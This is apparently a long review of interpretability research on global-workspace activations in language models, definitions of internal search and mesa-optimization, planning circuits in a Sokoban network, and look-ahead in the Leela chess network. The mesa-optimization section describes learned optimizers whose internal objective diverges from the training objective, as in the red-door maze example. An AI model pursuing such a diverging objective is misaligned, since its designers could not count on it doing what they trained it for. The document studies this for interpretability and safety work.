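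Other parts of the activations also carry information about spiders, and Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether these matter as much as the J-space. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept from the model's average activations and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part, which held most of the variation, did so in 28 per cent. This fell to 6 per cent when they also kept the J-space from changing, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

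A model can use the same content for many purposes. The same intervention, exchanging "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may represent them badly.

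Some processing does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and could detect when a French sentence interrupted it. The results were similar across eight passages.

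General damage would not make the model output "Victor Hugo". The result also means that the model represents the language in at least two forms, and that changing the form used to report the language leaves the form used to write in it intact.

Removing the J-space more broadly gave a similar division. The researchers deleted the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers, but spared tokens that the model was already likely to output next. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text. Under the heaviest ablation, it fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, and well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

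These ablations show only half of a double dissociation, since none of them spoiled the automatic tasks and spared the reasoning.

The network's weights also make the J-space well suited to sharing information. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify its directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies its contents from one position to another. In one experiment, researchers planted a concept in the activations and asked the model whether it had noticed any injected thought. The model reported the concept 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent after they disabled the top 1 per cent of these heads. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the reports. Disabling the top heads changed the model's preferred next token at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, so these heads matter much more for passing on concepts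 than for routine prediction.

The J-space looks like a part with a distinct function, but not like a module for one kind of task. The model can use it for arithmetic, geography and translation, and a change made there for one purpose will also affect other processes that read the same concept. The experiments do not identify the specialised processors that the theory places around the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of encapsulated modules.

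The *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, includes responses from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache point out that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections. The J-space instead runs through ordinary neurons that also carry other content. It does not fit the orthogonal or linear definition of a module either. There are more token directions than dimensions, and in the middle layers they spread over most of the residual stream, so no fixed block of coordinates could contain the J-space and exclude the rest of the model's processing.

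## What counts as search inside a network

A module that picks chess moves could work out what several moves lead to and compare the results, or it could react to patterns on the board. Only the first method is internal search, though researchers disagree about where the boundary between the two lies. Finding the module does not tell us which method it uses.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the usual starting definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for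 "below"), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective.

The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to search for routes to red things instead, which would work in those mazes but fail in one with a blue door.

The definition concerns how a system works, not what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Similarly, a network could be very good at reaching some outcome only because training gave it good heuristics, without searching itself.

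### Why narrowing down possibilities is not enough

Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count image classifiers as optimizers, although a classifier seems at first to fit the definition. *Searching for Search* points out that a classifier takes in a huge range of possible images, including noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them down layer by layer until most of the probability is on one class. The classifier also scores every class and outputs the highest-scoring one.

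An ordinary image classifier has no objective against which it checks its candidates. It computes the score for "cat" directly from features such as fur and pointed ears. By contrast, a program does search if it draws a typical picture for each of 1,000 labels, measures how much each picture differs from the photograph, and outputs the label with the smallest difference. The labels are its candidates and the difference is its objective. If we changed the measure to compare only colours, the same program would find the label whose picture best matches the photograph in colour. We would have to retrain the classifier to do this, because it has no such measure to change.

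The same goes for a language model that gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and colleagues note that even an attention layer might technically qualify as search, since it scans many inputs and reweights them, but they consider this an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

### Three pictures of how a network might decide

Search, in the narrowest sense, means listing candidates and scoring them. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best one. He treats search as a matter of degree, so a process that considers more candidates is more search-like.

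Vendrov's usage follows Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which separates two things that people call optimization. A selection process can evaluate many options before it commits to any. A control process gets only one attempt and has to steer it well. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and still set its course by formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller when viewed from outside, because every move in a real game counts, but it uses selection to choose each move.

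John Wentworth thinks that listing options and scoring them leaves out most of what people do when they plan. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he gives the example of someone planning a grocery trip. Their calendar is full and there are shops everywhere, so they look for a free hour first and then pick a shop near where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip is better left until late in the day. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans at once, so the person can leave the details for later and doesn't have to imagine and rank complete trips.

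Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable by definition. It can also call itself on smaller problems. For example, a route-finder planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

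General-purpose search still needs heuristics to be efficient, but it can produce them by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a rough guide to which way to explore. Such a heuristic depends much more on the environment than on the goal, so it often remains useful when the goal changes.

The third picture is a large collection of heuristics. Hobbhahn and colleagues compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of possible moves and relies on habits instead, many of them formed over years of searching such trees slowly. The chosen move therefore approximates the result of a search. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect networks to use a messy stack of heuristics, some of which resemble parts of a search algorithm.

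The same procedure can count as search under one of these pictures and not under another. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations by a fixed sequence of steps, without trying out candidate solutions. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call this search, but points out that Wentworth's definition seems to include it. The choice of definition also affects what researchers should look for. *Searching for Search* suggests that a chess network might search over threats that any good plan has to deal with. Someone who looked only for candidate moves would miss this.

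### The limit set by the number of layers

If a player has 30 legal moves a turn, four turns give 30⁴ = 810,000 possible lines of play. An ordinary chess program can go through them one after another until it runs out of time. A transformer with 50 layers can't, because each token passes through the layers only once, from first to last.

A transformer also can't reuse one routine across layers, because each layer has its own weights. If a search needs to score positions at ten different layers, training has to produce the scoring routine ten times. A recurrent network avoids this duplication by reusing its weights, and Hubinger and colleagues expected its memory to make mesa-optimizers more likely.

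A single pass could still search if it pruned most of the options. Keeping only the three most promising moves each turn would leave 3⁴ = 81 lines. But most of the narrowing would then come from the heuristics that picked those moves. *Searching for Search* measures this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Cutting 810,000 lines to 81 takes about 13 bits, and choosing one of the 81 takes only about six more.

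The network could also consider many options in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that find paths from one point to another in a graph. They hypothesise that the network stores, for each point, the set of points reachable within a certain number of steps. At each layer, attention finds a point at the edge of this set and merges in that point's own set. This can double the range at each layer, so a network that starts with a range of one step could in theory cover 32 steps after five layers.

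This is efficient because the network tracks points instead of routes. A maze with 100 squares can have a vast number of routes, but the network only has to track the 100 squares. The method is less efficient in chess, because the lines of play lead to a great many different positions.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which such information guides a choice. For each neighbour of the current point, attention computes a number that is positive exactly when the goal lies within a fixed number of steps of that neighbour. This lets the network evaluate every neighbour without listing routes. Another attention head identifies the points already visited.

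Language models can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. One reader of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) noted that a model can use a decision from an earlier position without putting it into words, because attention gives later positions access to it. But a decision made at layer 20 is available to later positions only above layer 20, so a chain of such steps eventually runs out of layers. Writing a token avoids this, because the next pass can use the token from the first layer.

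### How far models look ahead in one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps models can handle without writing anything down. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model received the connections, the centre and the end point of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can beat chance only by connecting the far end of the branch with the near one. They trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it credit only for the final answer.

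A small eight-layer transformer learned to handle three steps but not four, and extra layers didn't help. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. A model counts as reaching a given number of steps if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

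The number of layers does not explain these results. Fine-tuned models that had learned from shorter branches could handle up to eight steps, yet no model learned anything useful when trained directly on six. Saparov and colleagues had trained small transformers to handle at least 15 steps by mixing easy problems with hard ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the method when only a complete solution earns credit. When they taught models to write out the steps, 20 training updates were enough for 20-step problems.

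It is doubtful whether the models in this experiment were searching. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path from the end point back to the centre. Only one connection leads back from each point on a branch, so a network can trace this path without comparing alternatives. Such tracing is look-ahead, which is weaker than search. The errors of the fine-tuned models fit this account. When Qwen2.5-7B faced branches longer than it could handle, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch, as if it had stopped tracing too early.

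### Why training might favour search

The main argument for expecting networks to search is that a search procedure can be much shorter than the list of answers it replaces. Memorising the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way forks takes 1,000 bits, and a maze with twice as many forks takes 2,000, but a program that can solve any maze stays the same length. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours simple networks strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

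They also give a simple model of how the variety of problems matters. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. It uses f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of search on each problem, and divides the rest among N kinds of problem that need different solutions. The total for each problem is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With five kinds of problem, training can provide 200 bits of ready-made solution for each, while a network that relies entirely on search gets only 100 bits. With 100 kinds of problem, the ready-made solutions shrink to 10 bits each, but search still provides 100. Search therefore becomes more attractive as problems become more varied, if the network has enough computation for it.

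Wentworth adds a reason why training might favour short procedures. A procedure that needs fewer parameters leaves more parameters free to take any value, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. He also thinks that solving smaller problems along the way favours a search process that accepts different goals, because a network can use the same process for every problem.

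### Replies to the compression argument

Vendrov objects that a short program can be very slow. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited, but gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, with, say, 50 consecutive steps and a limited amount of memory, and keeps whatever gives the best results. Computation used to compare candidates can't be used for a better set of heuristics.

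Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They thought a penalty on running time would work against mesa-optimizers because it would favor heuristics prepared in advance. Vendrov accepts that search may work better in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Both would therefore expect networks to use search in some tasks and not in others.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree more deeply about whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. In the comments on his post, Vendrov argues that it favours functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. For instance, if a model were one large table of numbers, the shortest description of its behaviour would usually be the full list of numbers. Wentworth's argument about the space of possible networks would then give little reason to expect search.

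Another difficulty is that gradient descent improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may never find a good algorithm if most of the algorithm's parts must be in place before any of them helps. The star graphs seem to be an example, since models failed to learn a six-step method directly but could carry it out after learning an easier version.

### Would search be a separate part?

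A network that searches might not have a search module. Hobbhahn and colleagues doubt that a transformer would devote a distinct part to search, because repeating the same operation in layer after layer seems like a poor use of limited space. They expect heuristics that skip steps or carry out several at once, and they think the amount of search-like computation grows gradually from one model to the next. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network and warn against reading it as an agent inside the network. They never claimed that search would have a separate part.

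As evidence, Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network they rate above the best humans even without its tree search. This shows how strong a single pass can be, but not how the network chooses its moves. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of a tree search, so it may have learned to reproduce those results without learning to search.

They also made testable predictions. They expected that a network that learns to solve mazes would not apply one procedure repeatedly, and that GPT-3 would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm could play both. One reader replied that superposition might leave enough room for a copy of a general search process in every layer, if that process helped with many tasks. The path-finding transformers seem to count against the maze prediction, since merging sets at every layer is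 one procedure applied repeatedly. But a researcher couldn't remove the search from such a network as a single block, because the search would run through most of the layers.

Looking for search inside a network may not be worthwhile. A search can range over actions, outcomes or stages in between, and it can generate, discard, score, merge or split options in almost any order. A definition that covers all of this is too broad to guide a researcher, while a narrower one may miss what the network does. Even if researchers find something like search, there may be no consistent objective behind it if the network approximates search with many heuristics. Individual steps, such as scoring an option, are easier to define and test for.

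### Criteria that a researcher can test

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, describes planning as choosing immediate actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. This suggests four criteria, some of which heuristics can also meet: the network represents plans, evaluates their consequences, chooses based on that evaluation, and performs better when it has more computation.

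Suppose a network guides a robot through a warehouse, where the robot can use either of two corridors. A probe that predicts the robot's next ten moves from the network's activations is evidence that the network represents a plan only if the probe does better than one given only the layout. If the network just follows the rule "keep to the left wall", the rule and the layout together determine the next ten moves, so a probe might predict them even though the network only ever computes the next one.

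Researchers can test whether the choice depends on the plan by intervening on the network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "causally active planning sites" only for sites that researchers have confirmed by activation patching. If the warehouse robot's choice depends on its plan, patching in a plan for the other corridor should make it turn the other way.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give a precise version of this test for text in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder feature counts as part of a plan if its direction promotes a word that the model will write later, and if subtracting that direction early on changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the planned word, and stops the planned word from appearing. They leave a case undecided if the word was already in the prompt, since the model might just be attending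 to it there, or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

A heuristic can still pass this test. The robot's network might recognise the warehouse, recall a memorised route and follow it. Changing the recalled route would change the robot's moves, even though the network never evaluated any other route. For the same reason, a language model can meet Nainani and colleagues' definition by selecting a single word in advance.

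Benefiting from extra computation also does not by itself show that a network searches. A recurrent network given more steps before it moves might use them to examine more routes. But it might need them only for information about a distant obstacle to spread through its activations, after which a simple rule could pick the corridor. A network that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't be given extra steps, so the lack of such evidence does not suggest that it doesn't search.

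Evaluating consequences is the hardest criterion for a heuristic to meet. Suppose the network represents a route through each of two corridors. If a researcher changes only the predicted outcome of the left-hand route, so that it ends at a blocked exit, the network should switch to the right. A rule such as "avoid corridors with shelves" might produce the same switch in familiar layouts, so the test needs cases where following the rule and comparing outcomes would lead to different choices. For example, the left corridor might contain a shelf but leave enough room to pass, while the right corridor looks clear but is a dead end. A large enough collection of heuristics could also handle that case. But if each new layout requires another special rule, and a single account based on predicted outcomes explains the network's choices in all of them, search is the better description.

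## Planning traced in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and if the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer solve the level. Researchers often use the game to test planning because a move that looks like progress can ruin the level many moves later.

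In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on levels with four boxes. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in model of the game and no routine for simulating moves. It learned from rewards for placing boxes and solving levels, and from a small penalty for every step.

The most studied version has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square from the values in the 3×3 block around it, using the same small blocks of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. A shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its hidden state carries over to the next move. After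 the third tick, a small ordinary network turns the last layer's channels into a move.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. Three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56 and 84 per cent. But a large network of the kind used for images, with neither planning structure nor memory, solved 96 per cent, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

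### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues also held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same picture repeatedly. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though training had never included such pauses.

In normal play, when it is given no pauses, the agent often creates its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the board unchanged. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

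The agent might simply have been wandering, but three results suggest that most cycles gave the network time to compute:

- Six forced pauses at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of pauses, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a waiting action that cost less than moving, it waited more. The total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant.

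The extra time mainly prevented premature pushes. In levels that the network could solve only with six pauses, without them it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Better play after a pause doesn't show what the network computes during the pause, so Thomas Bush and colleagues used linear probes to find out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never".

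Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the square's contents from the board. That baseline is easy to beat, because one square of the board contains little information about a route, whereas the activations there can include information from other squares.

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes got steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions formed connected routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often with several routes growing at once. In some levels, a short route that could not work appeared first and a longer one replaced it.

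To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for a movement only at the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest of the long route. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random directions of similar size. When the two routes were for a box instead of the agent, the intervention succeeded in 80.6 per cent of levels, compared with 4.1 per cent for random directions.

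These levels were simple and handmade. On much harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the predicted direction of a box at a single square, and the box moved in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The network often ignored changes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

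### Path channels

A probe can combine activations that the network uses with others that only correlate with them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025; ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
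| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, global | The next move, across the whole board | 4 |
| Objects | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
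| No label | Nothing that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will move right.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves between 10 and 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different moves from the same square. If one box will pass through a square going right and another will later pass through it going down, a long-term channel stores the later move. Once the first box has gone through, a short-term channel takes over storing the later move.

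### A path traced by hand

Suppose a box is at row 1, column 1, written (1,1), and its target is at (3,3). A wall fills (2,2), but the other squares are open and the agent has room to get behind the box. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. This example simplifies the real network, which spreads each job over several channels.

Kernels that respond to the colours of boxes and targets start the paths. They mark "down" and "right" at the box's square, (1,1). They also mark "right" at (3,2) and "down" at (2,3), because either push would put a box on the target.

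Plan extension kernels then lengthen these paths from both ends. A box that goes down from (1,1) lands on (2,1), so a forward kernel copies "down" to (2,1). In the same way, "right" spreads from (1,1) to (1,2). Backward kernels work from the target. Before a box can go right from (3,2) it has to get there, so "right" spreads back to (3,1), and "down" spreads back from (2,3) to (1,3). The fragments now form two complete routes:

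- down from (1,1), down from (2,1), right from (3,1), right from (3,2)
- right from (1,1), right from (1,2), down from (1,3), down from (2,3)

Neither route needed a turning kernel, because the fragments happened to meet at the corners. Elsewhere, turning kernels copy activation from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

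The forward kernel would also copy "right" from (3,2) to the target, so the plan would push the box back off the target. Negative contributions at the target cancel this, and similar contributions stop paths at walls.

The network still has to choose a route. At the box's square, the channels for different directions suppress one another. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and that in each round a channel gains half its own strength and loses half its rival's. The strengths become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. One round later, "right" is below zero, and the box will go down. In the real network, only short-term channels compete like this, so plans for later moves survive.

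If there is also a wall at (3,2), the lower route can get as far as (3,1) and turn right, but it then meets a negative value at the wall. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so this value weakens "right" at (3,1), then "down" at (2,1), and finally "down" at (1,1). As a result, the network takes the route that starts by going right. The network can thus backtrack without a separate mechanism.

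To push the box down from (1,1), the agent must stand just above it, so other kernels copy the box's "down" into an agent-down channel one square higher. The agent channels also find a path from the agent to that square. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, and the final layers use it to choose the action. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

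This also suggests why pausing helps. A kernel can extend a path by only one square each time the network applies it, so joining distant fragments takes several ticks.

### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing that of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues set the chosen channels' previous values to zero at each step but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased the memory of a random 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

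They then edited the plan directly. Across 10,000 moves, changing the box and agent channels made the agent take a different intended action 88.1 per cent of the time. This measure is lenient because any alternative action counted as a success. Editing the box channels alone worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. Editing the agent channels alone worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Editing the next-action channels worked about 99 per cent of the time, but these channels come just before the output, so this result shows little about planning.

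Two experiments tested individual steps of the mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the wall experiment across 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values when directions compete, which may explain the difference.

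Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers improve the network. It was trained only on 10×10 boards, but its three layers can process boards of any size. The final part can't, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that chooses the move. On larger boards, activation faded as paths grew longer, so some paths never reached their targets. When the researchers strengthened the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state, the network solved a 40×40 level that it had failed before.

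The paper is inconsistent about how much strengthening this took. In the main text, multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 solved the level. In an appendix, the factor was 1.2, and at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop. The appendix is probably right, since it describes both results in detail. It also reports that strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The experiment supports the explanation that paths fade with distance, but it doesn't show that the extension kernels alone were responsible.

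Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also showed the same competition between directions. An automatic method identified their channels, so nobody has checked them as thoroughly as the original network's.

### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues initially concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search as forming more than one whole or partial plan, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no probe that could read a plan's value, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

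The candidates in the path channels are partial routes, and several can be active at once. The extension kernels act as part of a transition model, because they encode where a push in each direction would take a box. Negative values at walls rule out moves that the game doesn't allow.

How the network evaluates candidate routes is less clear. The strength of the activation at each square marks a move as part of a route and also helps determine whether the network chooses that route. In an early talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had guessed that the network would instead hold candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how good it was. A probe for the value of a whole plan failed, perhaps because the path channels contain no such value.

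This strength doesn't measure a route's length either, even though every step reduces the reward. The researchers gave the network a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started it with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

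The network's choice between routes depends partly on how quickly each one forms, but a route that runs into a wall also weakens and can lose to one that doesn't. Changing only the values at the wall changes which route the network plans. This is close to a test that alters a route's predicted outcome and leaves everything else alone. One procedure that extends and prunes paths explains this result more simply than a collection of separate rules for different layouts would. "Search" is therefore a reasonable description of how the network finds a route for a single box.

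Whether the network searches over solutions to a whole level is less clear. The order in which boxes are placed matters in Sokoban because a box placed too early can block the others, but the experiments don't show the network comparing different orders. The agent sometimes moves one box partway, turns to another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch.

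The team makes the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. It had already used the term for the network in the blog post *Pacing Outside the Box*. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and say that they can identify its plans, its transition model and "sort of a value function". The paper says that the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, although its abstract refers more cautiously to a "planning-like algorithm".

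Whether the claim holds depends mainly on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The network represents the targets explicitly and builds paths back from them, but nobody has found a separate measure that it uses to score complete plans. The researchers point out that the path channels do not reflect the penalty for each step, so the learned values differ from the training reward. This is weak evidence of a different objective, because the speed at which paths connect usually produces the same preference for short routes.

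*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, an earlier post by one of the team, describes a network that finds a path by eliminating the branches that lead nowhere. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says it is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because its range of goals is so limited. The Sokoban network also handles pushes and several boxes, but its known mechanism is still specialised for finding routes on a grid.

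The search is also spread across the network rather than confined to a separate part. Path channels make up 59 of the 96 channels and appear in all three layers. However, because the network is recurrent, it applies the same procedure repeatedly, which Hobbhahn and colleagues had not expected of networks that solve mazes.

Besides the 21 channels without labels, the reverse engineering has other gaps. The labelled channels contain more than their labels describe. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves, the average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for combined path channels. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes changes the plan for no reason that they can identify.

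The network's layout also made this work unusually easy. Every channel is a map of the board, so a 3×3 kernel can represent a push by moving activation to the next square. When Guez and colleagues replaced these maps with an ordinary LSTM, which has no such layout, it solved only 74 per cent of the easiest levels, and a simpler LSTM gained nothing from extra thinking time. The network without recurrence in which Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning was also convolutional. A network without a map of the board would have to represent positions and moves in some other way, and researchers might not be able to recognise its plans by looking at individual channels.

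## Look-ahead in a chess network and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine. It combines a neural network with a tree search, a separate program that tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The network can also play without the search by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. One version playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

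Like the Sokoban network, the most studied version of Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board. But it is a transformer, with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. It runs through its layers once per position, so it can't take extra steps to extend a plan. It scores each move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square.

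Leela's developers trained this network to imitate the results of tree searches run by an earlier model. For each position, the network learned to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. As with AlphaGo Zero, this training did not necessarily teach the network to search by itself.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions where simple pattern recognition was least likely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the second by the player who moves first.

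The researchers discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and the smaller network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. This left about 22,500 puzzles that were hard for the smaller network but solved by Leela, with a fairly predictable reply from the opponent.

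Activation patching also needs a second version of each position, in which the original move is no longer good. If the two versions differed a lot, patching almost any square would change the output. The researchers therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving one piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the smaller, weaker network's. To keep the difference subtle, they then picked the change that affected the smaller network's output least.

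### From the third move back to the first

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. An altered version of the puzzle differs on h6. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 mattered most because the inputs differed there. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, even though the rook would reach it only on the third move. In the late layers, g6 mattered most. It is one of the two squares from which the network computes the first move's score.

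The same sequence appeared across the whole dataset. The researchers measured each effect by the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

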